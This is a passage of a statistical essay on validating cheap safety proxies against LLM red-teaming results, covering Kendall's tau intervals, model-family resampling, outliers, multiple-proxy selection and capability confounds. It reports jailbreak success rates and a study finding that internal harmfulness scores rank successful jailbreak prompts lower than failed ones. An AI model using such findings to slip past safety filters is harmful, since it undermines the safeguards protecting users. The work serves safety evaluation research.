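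The nine-test average in SSP-Bench is a more extreme case. The benchmark's 20 models come from eight developers. Removing Alibaba's Qwen models raises tau to 0.47, above the published 95% interval's upper limit of 0.36. Recomputing tau from the published scores without any one of the other seven developers gives values between −0.11 and −0.02. Resampling eight developers with replacement leaves out Alibaba (7/8)⁸ = 34% of the time, and tau then varies around 0.47, so an interval from resampling developers would almost certainly extend above 0.47.

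The right way to define a model family isn't always obvious. Six of the 24 models that Beyer and colleagues name derive from Mistral 7B, and six different organisations published them. Grouping by developer would treat these models as unrelated, so grouping by base model is better here. But Gray Swan AI, a security company, published versions of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with the same circuit-breaker defence, which may make those two alike in the respect that matters for safety. A careful researcher would try more than one grouping and report the widest interval.

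The right grouping also depends on who will use the proxy. A developer who will apply the proxy only to its own checkpoints needs several separate training runs, but no evidence from other developers. It should resample whole runs instead of individual checkpoints, because neighbouring checkpoints from one run are nearly identical.

Resampling families works poorly when there are very few of them. Six families allow only 462 different resamples, and each family is missing from about a third of the draws. Wang and colleagues describe their interval as a check on how much the result depends on particular developers, not as a calibrated test. With three or four families, reporting tau with each family removed in turn is probably more informative than any interval.

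### Extreme models and close pairs

A precise tau can still reflect the wrong comparison because, as with direct prompting, part of it can come from extreme models that almost any attack breaks. The table shows how much these models contribute to tau on a panel of 20 if the proxy separates them from the rest but orders all other pairs at random.

| Extreme models out of 20 | Average tau |
|---|---|
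| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.53 |

With five extreme models, the average tau already exceeds the significance threshold of 0.33. But a developer who used the metric to choose between two models from the main group would do no better than chance.

Machine translation researchers faced this problem before AI safety researchers did. They too have many cheap automatic metrics meant to reproduce an expensive measure, human ratings of translations. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) reanalysed the metrics from a 2019 competition in which 22 systems translated from English into German. Two systems were much worse than the others.

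| Metric | Pearson's correlation, all 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2, which scores translations without a human reference translation, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across the full panel, but its scores for the 20 ordinary systems were unrelated to those ratings. The outliers also made BLEU and YiSi-1 look almost equally good, although the two metrics differed on the ordinary systems.

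Tau is much less sensitive than Pearson's correlation to two outliers, because it doesn't depend on how far away they are. A metric that only separated two systems from the other 20 would get an average tau of 40/231, or 0.17. This is a good reason to prefer tau. But tau does not protect against extreme models when they make up a quarter or half of the panel, as the table of extreme models shows. Safety panels that mix undefended open models with heavily trained ones can easily have that many.

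To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues compute how far each system's human score lies from the median. They divide this distance by 1.483 times the median distance and remove systems whose result is above 2.5. For example, six models with attack success rates of 8%, 10%, 11%, 13%, 14% and 95% have a median rate of 12% and a median distance of 2 points. The rule removes the last model, which scores 83/(1.483 × 2) ≈ 28, and keeps the other five. They apply the rule only to human scores, because an odd combination of human and metric scores may be due to a real error in the metric.

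The rule wouldn't help if half the models were near 5% and half near 95%, because the median would lie in between and no model would count as an outlier. Computing tau separately within each group would show the problem.

Removing outliers can also make a proxy look better than it is. For translation from Gujarati into English, YiSi-2 had a correlation of −0.57 with human ratings on all 11 systems and 0.82 without one outlier, whose score was badly wrong. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. For a safety proxy, a model with such an inaccurate score could be the most dangerous one in the panel, so it makes sense to publish both correlations.

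### Narrow ranges

Proxies usually look worse on a narrow range of models because their errors are larger relative to the differences between the models. Suppose a proxy's score is the criterion plus random error of a constant size, with the criterion and the error both normally distributed. On a panel where Pearson's correlation is 0.90, tau is about 0.71. If the criterion's standard deviation is half as large, the correlation falls to 0.72 and tau to 0.51. If it is a quarter as large, tau falls to 0.30.

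A tau of 0.83 on models ranging from well defended to completely broken therefore doesn't show that the metric would rank a shortlist of the safest few as accurately. A researcher could report the share of correctly ordered pairs separately for models whose attack success rates differ by less than 10 points, by 10 to 30 points, and by more than 30 points.

A correlation computed on only the top four or five models tells us almost nothing. Organisers of the translation competition had found that correlations often fell, sometimes below zero, when they kept only the best systems, and they suspected that metrics fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues instead moved a window of fixed size along the ranking, from the worst systems to the best. With four systems per window, the correlations varied wildly. For German into English, BLEU agreed perfectly with human ratings on the systems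 ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 on those ranked first to fourth, even though the two windows share three of their four systems.

Tau couldn't have changed that much. If tau is 1 for four systems, replacing one leaves three concordant pairs among the other three, so tau can fall no lower than 0. But a fall from 1 to 0 after replacing one system would still be worrying. With larger windows, the correlations were more stable and showed no consistent trend with system quality. Mathur and colleagues concluded that they had too few systems to tell whether the metrics were less reliable for good systems.

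### More prompts cannot replace more models

The agent-safety benchmarks had precise scores but still gave unstable correlations, because extra prompts make each score more precise but don't increase the number of models. Even if every score were exact, Kendall's tau between two unrelated measurements of ten models would have a standard deviation of 0.25.

Using fewer prompts on more models can make the estimate of tau more precise for red-teaming too. The ensemble of Beyer and colleagues attacked 33 models with 300 requests each. The same computing time would cover 99 models of similar size with 100 requests each. If all the models were independent and tau were 0.60, the interval would narrow from 0.42–0.73 to 0.51–0.68. Researchers can cut the prompts only so far, because the noisier scores would lower tau somewhat. Direct prompting is fast enough to keep all 300 requests while the slower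 attacks run on a random third of them.

Finding enough independent models is harder. Helm and colleagues collected 82 models, but they came from only 24 providers. With one model from each provider, the interval for a tau of 0.60 would be 0.38 to 0.75. A margin of 0.10 requires 73 independent models. Including several models per provider would narrow the interval, but only to the extent that each model's safety depends on factors the provider's other models don't share.

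## Comparing several proxies on the same models

The intervals for tau assume the researcher tested a single proxy. Most researchers try several, and on a small panel the best of them can look good by luck. There are 5,040 ways to order seven models, and 76 of them have at most three discordant pairs with the criterion. A worthless proxy therefore reaches a tau of 0.71 or more about 1.5% of the time. Among 20 independent worthless proxies, the probability that at least one reaches that tau is 1 − (1 − 0.015)²⁰, or about 26%.

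The table shows the average tau of the best proxy when all of them are worthless.

| Models | Best of 5 proxies | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Real proxies are seldom independent. Twenty slightly different refusal tests may rank the models in nearly the same order, in which case the risk on seven models stays closer to 1.5% than to 26%. But researchers tend to undercount their attempts. Changing the judge, dropping a subset of the requests, or switching to another score on the same benchmark each give the proxy another chance to succeed.

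Picking the proxy with the highest observed tau also tends to overstate its true tau, even when all the proxies work. Suppose ten proxies each have a true tau of 0.60, and their errors on a panel of 20 models are independent. The highest observed tau will then be about 0.74 on average, although that proxy is no better than the others.

### How many proxies a panel allows

There is no universal limit on the number of proxies, because it depends on the size of the panel and on how well the best proxy does. The simplest correction for multiple tests, called Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by the number of proxies tried. On seven models, counting only positive agreement, it allows the following numbers before the corrected p-value passes 0.05:

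| Best tau | Discordant pairs | Chance for one worthless proxy | Most proxies allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.02% | 252 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.14% | 36 |
| 0.81 | 2 | 0.54% | 9 |
| 0.71 | 3 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 0.62 | 4 | 3.5% | 1 |

A tau of 0.60 on ten models remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons if the researcher tried no more than six proxies. With 20 independent models, the same tau would remain significant even if the researcher had tried more than 400.

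The Bonferroni correction is too strict when the proxies resemble one another. A permutation test can account for the resemblance, so that twenty near-copies of one proxy count as little more than one attempt. The researcher shuffles the criterion's scores among the models, computes tau for every proxy and records the largest. After several thousand shuffles, the corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which the largest tau was at least as high as the largest in the real data.

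A researcher who fixes the proxy in advance doesn't need the correction. This requires writing down the requests, the judge, the scoring rule and the version of tau before seeing any red-teaming results, because trying a different option afterwards would count as another attempt.

A researcher who doesn't know which proxy to pick can use one set of models to choose it and another to test it. The choice doesn't inflate tau on the second set, provided that no model family appears in both sets. However, testing on fewer models makes the estimate of tau less precise. Splitting 20 models into two groups of ten makes the interval for a tau of 0.60 about 60% wider than it would be with all 20.

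Rotating the held-out family wastes fewer models. The researcher sets one family aside, picks the best proxy on the rest, and checks how that proxy orders the pairs that include a model from the held-out family. Repeating this for every family estimates how well the selection rule works. If the rule picks different proxies in different rounds, that is a sign that the researcher can't tell from this panel which one is best.

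### Whether one proxy beats another

Beyer and colleagues report a tau of 0.83 for direct prompting and 0.73 for the next-best proxy, with overlapping intervals. The overlap doesn't settle whether direct prompting is better, because both taus come from the same models and the same red-teaming results. If the panel includes a few models that are hard to rank, both taus fall, and the difference between them may hardly change.

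Suppose the taus for two proxies each have a standard deviation of 0.11. If they were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.16, so a gap of 0.15 could easily be chance. If their correlation across possible panels is 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.07, and the same gap is about two standard deviations.

A paired bootstrap directly measures the uncertainty in the difference between two proxies' taus. It works like the bootstrap for a single tau, except that the researcher computes both taus on each draw of models and records the difference. Here too, drawing whole model families allows for related models.

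Wang and colleagues used the method on agent benchmarks, but compared one benchmark's correlations with two outcomes instead of two proxies' correlations with one criterion. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with safety under jailbreaks was 0.59 higher than its adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks. Resampling models gave an interval of 0.07 to 1.10 for this difference, and resampling developers lowered the bottom of the interval to 0.00. With 19 models from eight developers, even a difference this large was barely distinguishable from zero.

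### Lessons from summarization metrics

Researchers in automatic summarization have the same problem as safety researchers, because they use cheap metrics in place of human ratings. One such metric is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) compares ways of calculating confidence intervals for a metric's correlation with human ratings, and ways of testing the difference between two metrics. The summarization systems in that paper correspond to models here, and the input documents to requests.

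To test the intervals, they split the systems and documents into halves, computed a 95% interval for one metric on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times on each of three sets of human ratings.

| Method | 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample documents only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resample systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
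| Resample both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Formula based on a normal distribution | 72% | 87% | 85% |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend resampling both because its results come closest to 95%, but 95% seems to be the wrong target. A correct 95% interval for the true correlation should contain the other half's correlation only about 83% of the time, because that correlation has chance errors of its own. By that standard, resampling both gives intervals that are too wide in two of the three cases, and the formula does reasonably well. Resampling only the documents gives intervals that are too narrow by either standard. A safety researcher who resamples only the requests would likewise get an interval too narrow for judging how a proxy will do on new models.

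Deutsch and colleagues also tested whether one metric beats another with a permutation test, which works by swapping scores. For two safety proxies and a panel of models, it goes like this:

1. Convert each proxy's scores to ranks, so that both use the same scale.
2. Compute the difference between the two taus.
3. Toss a coin for each model, and if it lands heads, swap the two proxies' ranks for that model.
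4. Recompute both taus and their difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.

If two proxies are interchangeable, swapping their results on some of the models should have no systematic effect on the difference between their taus. The p-value is the share of differences produced by these swaps that are at least as large as the real one. With seven models there are only 128 possible patterns of swaps, compared with more than a million with 20.

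Deutsch and colleagues preferred a version of the test that swaps the scores of individual summaries. To compare its power with the power of other tests, they made a deliberately worse copy of ROUGE that scored only a random part of each summary. With 16 systems, their test detected the difference between the copy and the original most often. The paired bootstrap and Williams' test, a standard formula for comparing two correlations that share a variable, almost never detected it at the system level.

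This simulation measured how often the tests found a real difference, but not how often they reported one that didn't exist. Such false positives are a concern when the swaps apply to individual summaries or requests. With hundreds of requests, each shuffled proxy gets about half of its scores from each original, so both shuffled proxies have nearly the same average for every model. Their taus then hardly differ, and an ordinary chance difference between the real proxies can look significant. Swapping a model's whole score avoids this, so it is safer for anyone who wants to generalise to new models.

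The same caution applies to the results for real metrics. Nearly all the intervals overlapped, and for one version of ROUGE on 16 systems the interval for tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84. Two newer metrics, QAEval and BERTScore, still came out better than several others in the permutation test. Metrics can differ even when their intervals overlap, but swapping individual summaries may have made these differences too easy to detect.

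Another weakness of Williams' test for safety proxies is that it detects differences mainly between strong correlations. In a machine translation competition where the metrics' correlations averaged 0.9, it found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations to an average of 0.6, it found three. The R package *cocor* offers tests for correlations that share a variable, but resampling is probably better for comparing taus on a small panel.

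### Capability as a shared cause

Even on a large panel of models, a proxy can match the red-teaming ranking more closely than other proxies do without measuring safety. If more capable models score higher on the proxy and also resist attacks better, the proxy and red-teaming rankings will agree even if the proxy is a test of general ability.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in safety benchmarks. They combined 26 chat models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score captured 71% of the variation. They then calculated its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer.

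About half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79. Jailbreak resistance correlated negatively with capability, at −0.31 for human-written templates, −0.43 for an attack in which a language model writes the prompts, and −0.28 for GCG. The more capable models on that panel were somewhat easier to jailbreak.

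A year later, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) found the opposite. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. The attackers were language models retrained to remove their refusals. The study tested more than 500 combinations of attacker and target, and each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. It measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

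To describe this, they used the log-odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), and defined the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds on MMLU-Pro minus the target's. In their median estimate across targets,

log-odds of attack success = 1.5 × gap − 0.7.

An attacker that scores 60% on MMLU-Pro would then have an ASR of about 63% against a target that scores 40%, 33% against one that scores 60%, and 10% against one that scores 80%. If every target followed this line exactly, red-teaming with any fixed attacker would rank the models' safety in the same order as their MMLU-Pro scores, and tau would be 1.

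Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B were far more robust than their capability predicted, presumably because of heavy safety training, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out when fitting the general trend. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the trend doesn't show that capability itself makes a model resist attacks.

Panfilov and colleagues seem to misread *Safetywashing* when they describe their result as consistent with it. *Safetywashing* converted attack success into attack failure, so its negative correlations mean that more capable models were less safe. The results may differ because *Safetywashing* used prompts prepared in advance, while Panfilov and colleagues let the attacker adapt. The choice of models also matters, because leaving out less capable but well-defended models makes capability look more protective.

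Wang and colleagues found correlations between knowledge and jailbreak safety of 0.08 on 21 models and 0.34 on 41, which lie between these two results. They also found large differences between developers after adjusting for knowledge, with the developer accounting for about 57% of the remaining variation in jailbreak ranks by their measure of effect size. A researcher therefore has to measure how strongly capability correlates with safety on their own panel of models, and also check the provider average.

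### Kendall's partial tau

Kendall's partial tau adjusts the agreement between proxy and criterion for a third ranking. Write P for the proxy, C for the criterion and K for capability. Then

partial tau = (τ_PC − τ_PK × τ_CK) / √((1 − τ_PK²)(1 − τ_CK²)).

Suppose the proxy and criterion have a tau of 0.60 with each other, and each has a tau of 0.70 with capability. Their partial tau, controlling for capability, is (0.60 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.22.

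Counting pairs shows what happened. Out of every 100 pairs of models, the three taus imply these numbers:

| | Criterion follows capability | Criterion reverses capability |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy follows capability | 75 | 10 |
| Proxy reverses capability | 10 | 5 |

The proxy orders 80 of the 100 pairs correctly, but in 75 of these the more capable model is also safer, so a capability test would have ordered them correctly too. Of the 15 pairs where the less capable model is safer, the proxy orders only five correctly. Partial tau is the correlation between the rows and columns of this table.

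The table also shows that capability alone would order 85 pairs correctly, so the proxy is worse than a capability benchmark whose results are probably already public. Reporting capability's tau with the criterion next to the proxy's would show this without any adjustment.

### What the adjustment misses

Partial tau doesn't fall to zero when capability explains all the agreement between proxy and criterion. Suppose the three scores follow a joint normal distribution, and the proxy and criterion are related only through capability, each with a tau of 0.70 with it. That tau corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.89, so the correlation between proxy and criterion is 0.89² = 0.79, which corresponds to a tau of 0.58. The partial tau is then (0.58 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0.18. The example's partial tau of 0.22 is only slightly higher, so it gives almost no evidence that the proxy measures anything besides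 capability.

Wang and colleagues adjusted Spearman's rho instead. They ranked the models on each measure, predicted the ranks of both safety measures from the capability ranks, and correlated the residuals. Under the same assumptions, this method would leave a correlation of only about 0.01 when capability explains everything, and about 0.08 in the example. It is probably the better choice when capability correlates strongly with both measures.

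Neither method can fully correct for a poor measure of capability. Wang and colleagues used two tests of academic knowledge, which may miss a model's skill with tools. If that skill affects both the proxy and the criterion, part of its influence remains after the adjustment. Both methods also assume that safety rises or falls steadily with capability. The models in the middle could be the least safe, because very weak models may fail to produce harmful answers that are useful, while very strong ones may refuse. An adjustment based on ranks would miss most of this pattern.

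Adjusting for capability can also remove useful information. If more capable models resist attacks because they understand a user's intentions better, capability is part of why they are safer. A buyer who only wants the safer of two models can use that information and needs the ordinary tau, while the adjusted tau matters more to a developer comparing versions of one model with nearly equal capability.

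### Internal scores that rank prompts backwards

Some proxies are based on a model's internal signals rather than its answers. An internal harmfulness score, for example, estimates whether a prompt is harmful before the model answers, using signals such as how much attention the model gives each part of the prompt. Researchers usually validate these scores by checking how well they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng et al., 2026) tested whether the scores also identify the prompts that succeed as attacks.

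One test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, plus a second version of each inside a jailbreak template. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the templates raised the rate of harmful answers to the harmful requests from 5% to 27%. They also lowered these requests' harmfulness scores, and the chance that a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one fell from 94% to 80%.

Among the 100 harmful requests in templates, 27 succeeded and 73 failed, giving 1,971 pairs of one success and one failure. The score was higher for the successful prompt in only 22% of these pairs, which is 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56 on tau's scale. A filter based on the score, set to block about 5% of harmless prompts, blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only four of the 27 successful ones.

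When Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on the same internal signals to predict attack success, it ranked the successful prompt higher in 93% of pairs. The signals therefore contained the information needed to predict success, but the ordinary score measured harmful intent instead.

The reversal doesn't hold for every model. When the score and the answers both came from Mistral, the figure was 47%, no different from chance, while for Qwen it was 8%. Automated judges assigned all the success labels, and agreement among the study's three judges was low.

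These rankings order prompts within a model, so they don't show that an internal score would rank models backwards. Averaged over many prompts, the score might still rank models correctly even if it misorders the prompts within each one. But the results do show that a score's ability to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones is no evidence that it ranks either prompts or models correctly. Researchers who want to use an internal score as a proxy have to test it against red-teaming on a panel of models, as they would any other proxy.

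### The procedure on an invented panel

Suppose a developer wants a cheap test to decide which models deserve full red-teaming, and requires a tau of at least 0.50 for this use. The three candidates are plain harmful requests, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and an internal harmfulness score. Before any red-teaming, the developer names plain requests as the main proxy and writes down the requests, the judge and the scoring rule for all three.

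It then chooses 20 models, two from each of ten families, without looking at their proxy scores. A quick trial on a few other models confirms that the attacks succeed neither almost always nor almost never. The full red-teaming uses 600 requests, with the same number of attempts for every model, and people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model. The rankings from two separate halves of the requests have a tau of 0.81, so the noise ceiling for a ranking based on one half is no higher than 0.90, and the criterion is stable enough to use.

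The developer uses different requests and a different judge for the proxies than for red-teaming, so that shared mistakes can't raise tau. It also runs a capability benchmark on every model, and the capability ranking has a tau of 0.49 with the red-teaming ranking. No two models tie, so all 190 pairs count.

| | Plain requests | Safety knowledge | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 160 | 148 | 120 |
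| Tau | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 95% interval, resampling families | 0.42 to 0.85 | 0.22 to 0.78 | −0.14 to 0.58 |
| Tau with capability | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Partial tau | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Tau expected from capability alone | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

The knowledge test orders 148 pairs correctly, only six more than capability does. The tau expected from capability alone, calculated under a joint normal distribution, is 0.45, so capability could account for most of the test's tau of 0.56. Plain requests have a tau far above what capability alone would produce. They also do better than a provider average, which the developer calculates for each model from earlier models by the same provider and which has a tau of 0.31.

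Plain requests have a tau 0.13 higher than the knowledge test's. Both proxies are right on 132 pairs and both are wrong on 14, so the difference comes from the other 44 pairs, of which plain requests get 28 right and the knowledge test 16. A paired bootstrap over families gives an interval of −0.08 to 0.33 for the difference, so the developer can't conclude that plain requests rank models better. It still has good reason to prefer them, because they depend less on capability.

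The developer also checks how the main proxy does on models of similar safety:

| Difference in red-team ASR | Pairs | In the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 points | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| 10 to 30 points | 65 | 56 (86%) |
| More than 30 points | 85 | 80 (94%) |

Plain requests can pick out models that are much less safe than the rest, but they are little better than chance at ranking two models within ten points of each other. The lower end of the interval for tau is also 0.42, below the minimum of 0.50. The developer therefore keeps the proxy unchanged and tests it again on models released later, from families that weren't in the panel. Until then, it uses the proxy to decide which models to red-team first, but still red-teams models that score well.

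The study reports tau-b for all three proxies, including the internal score that failed. It also gives the number of ties, the models and their families, and the counting rule for attack success rate (ASR). It publishes every model's scores so that others can recompute the result without a particular model family or with a different measure of capability.
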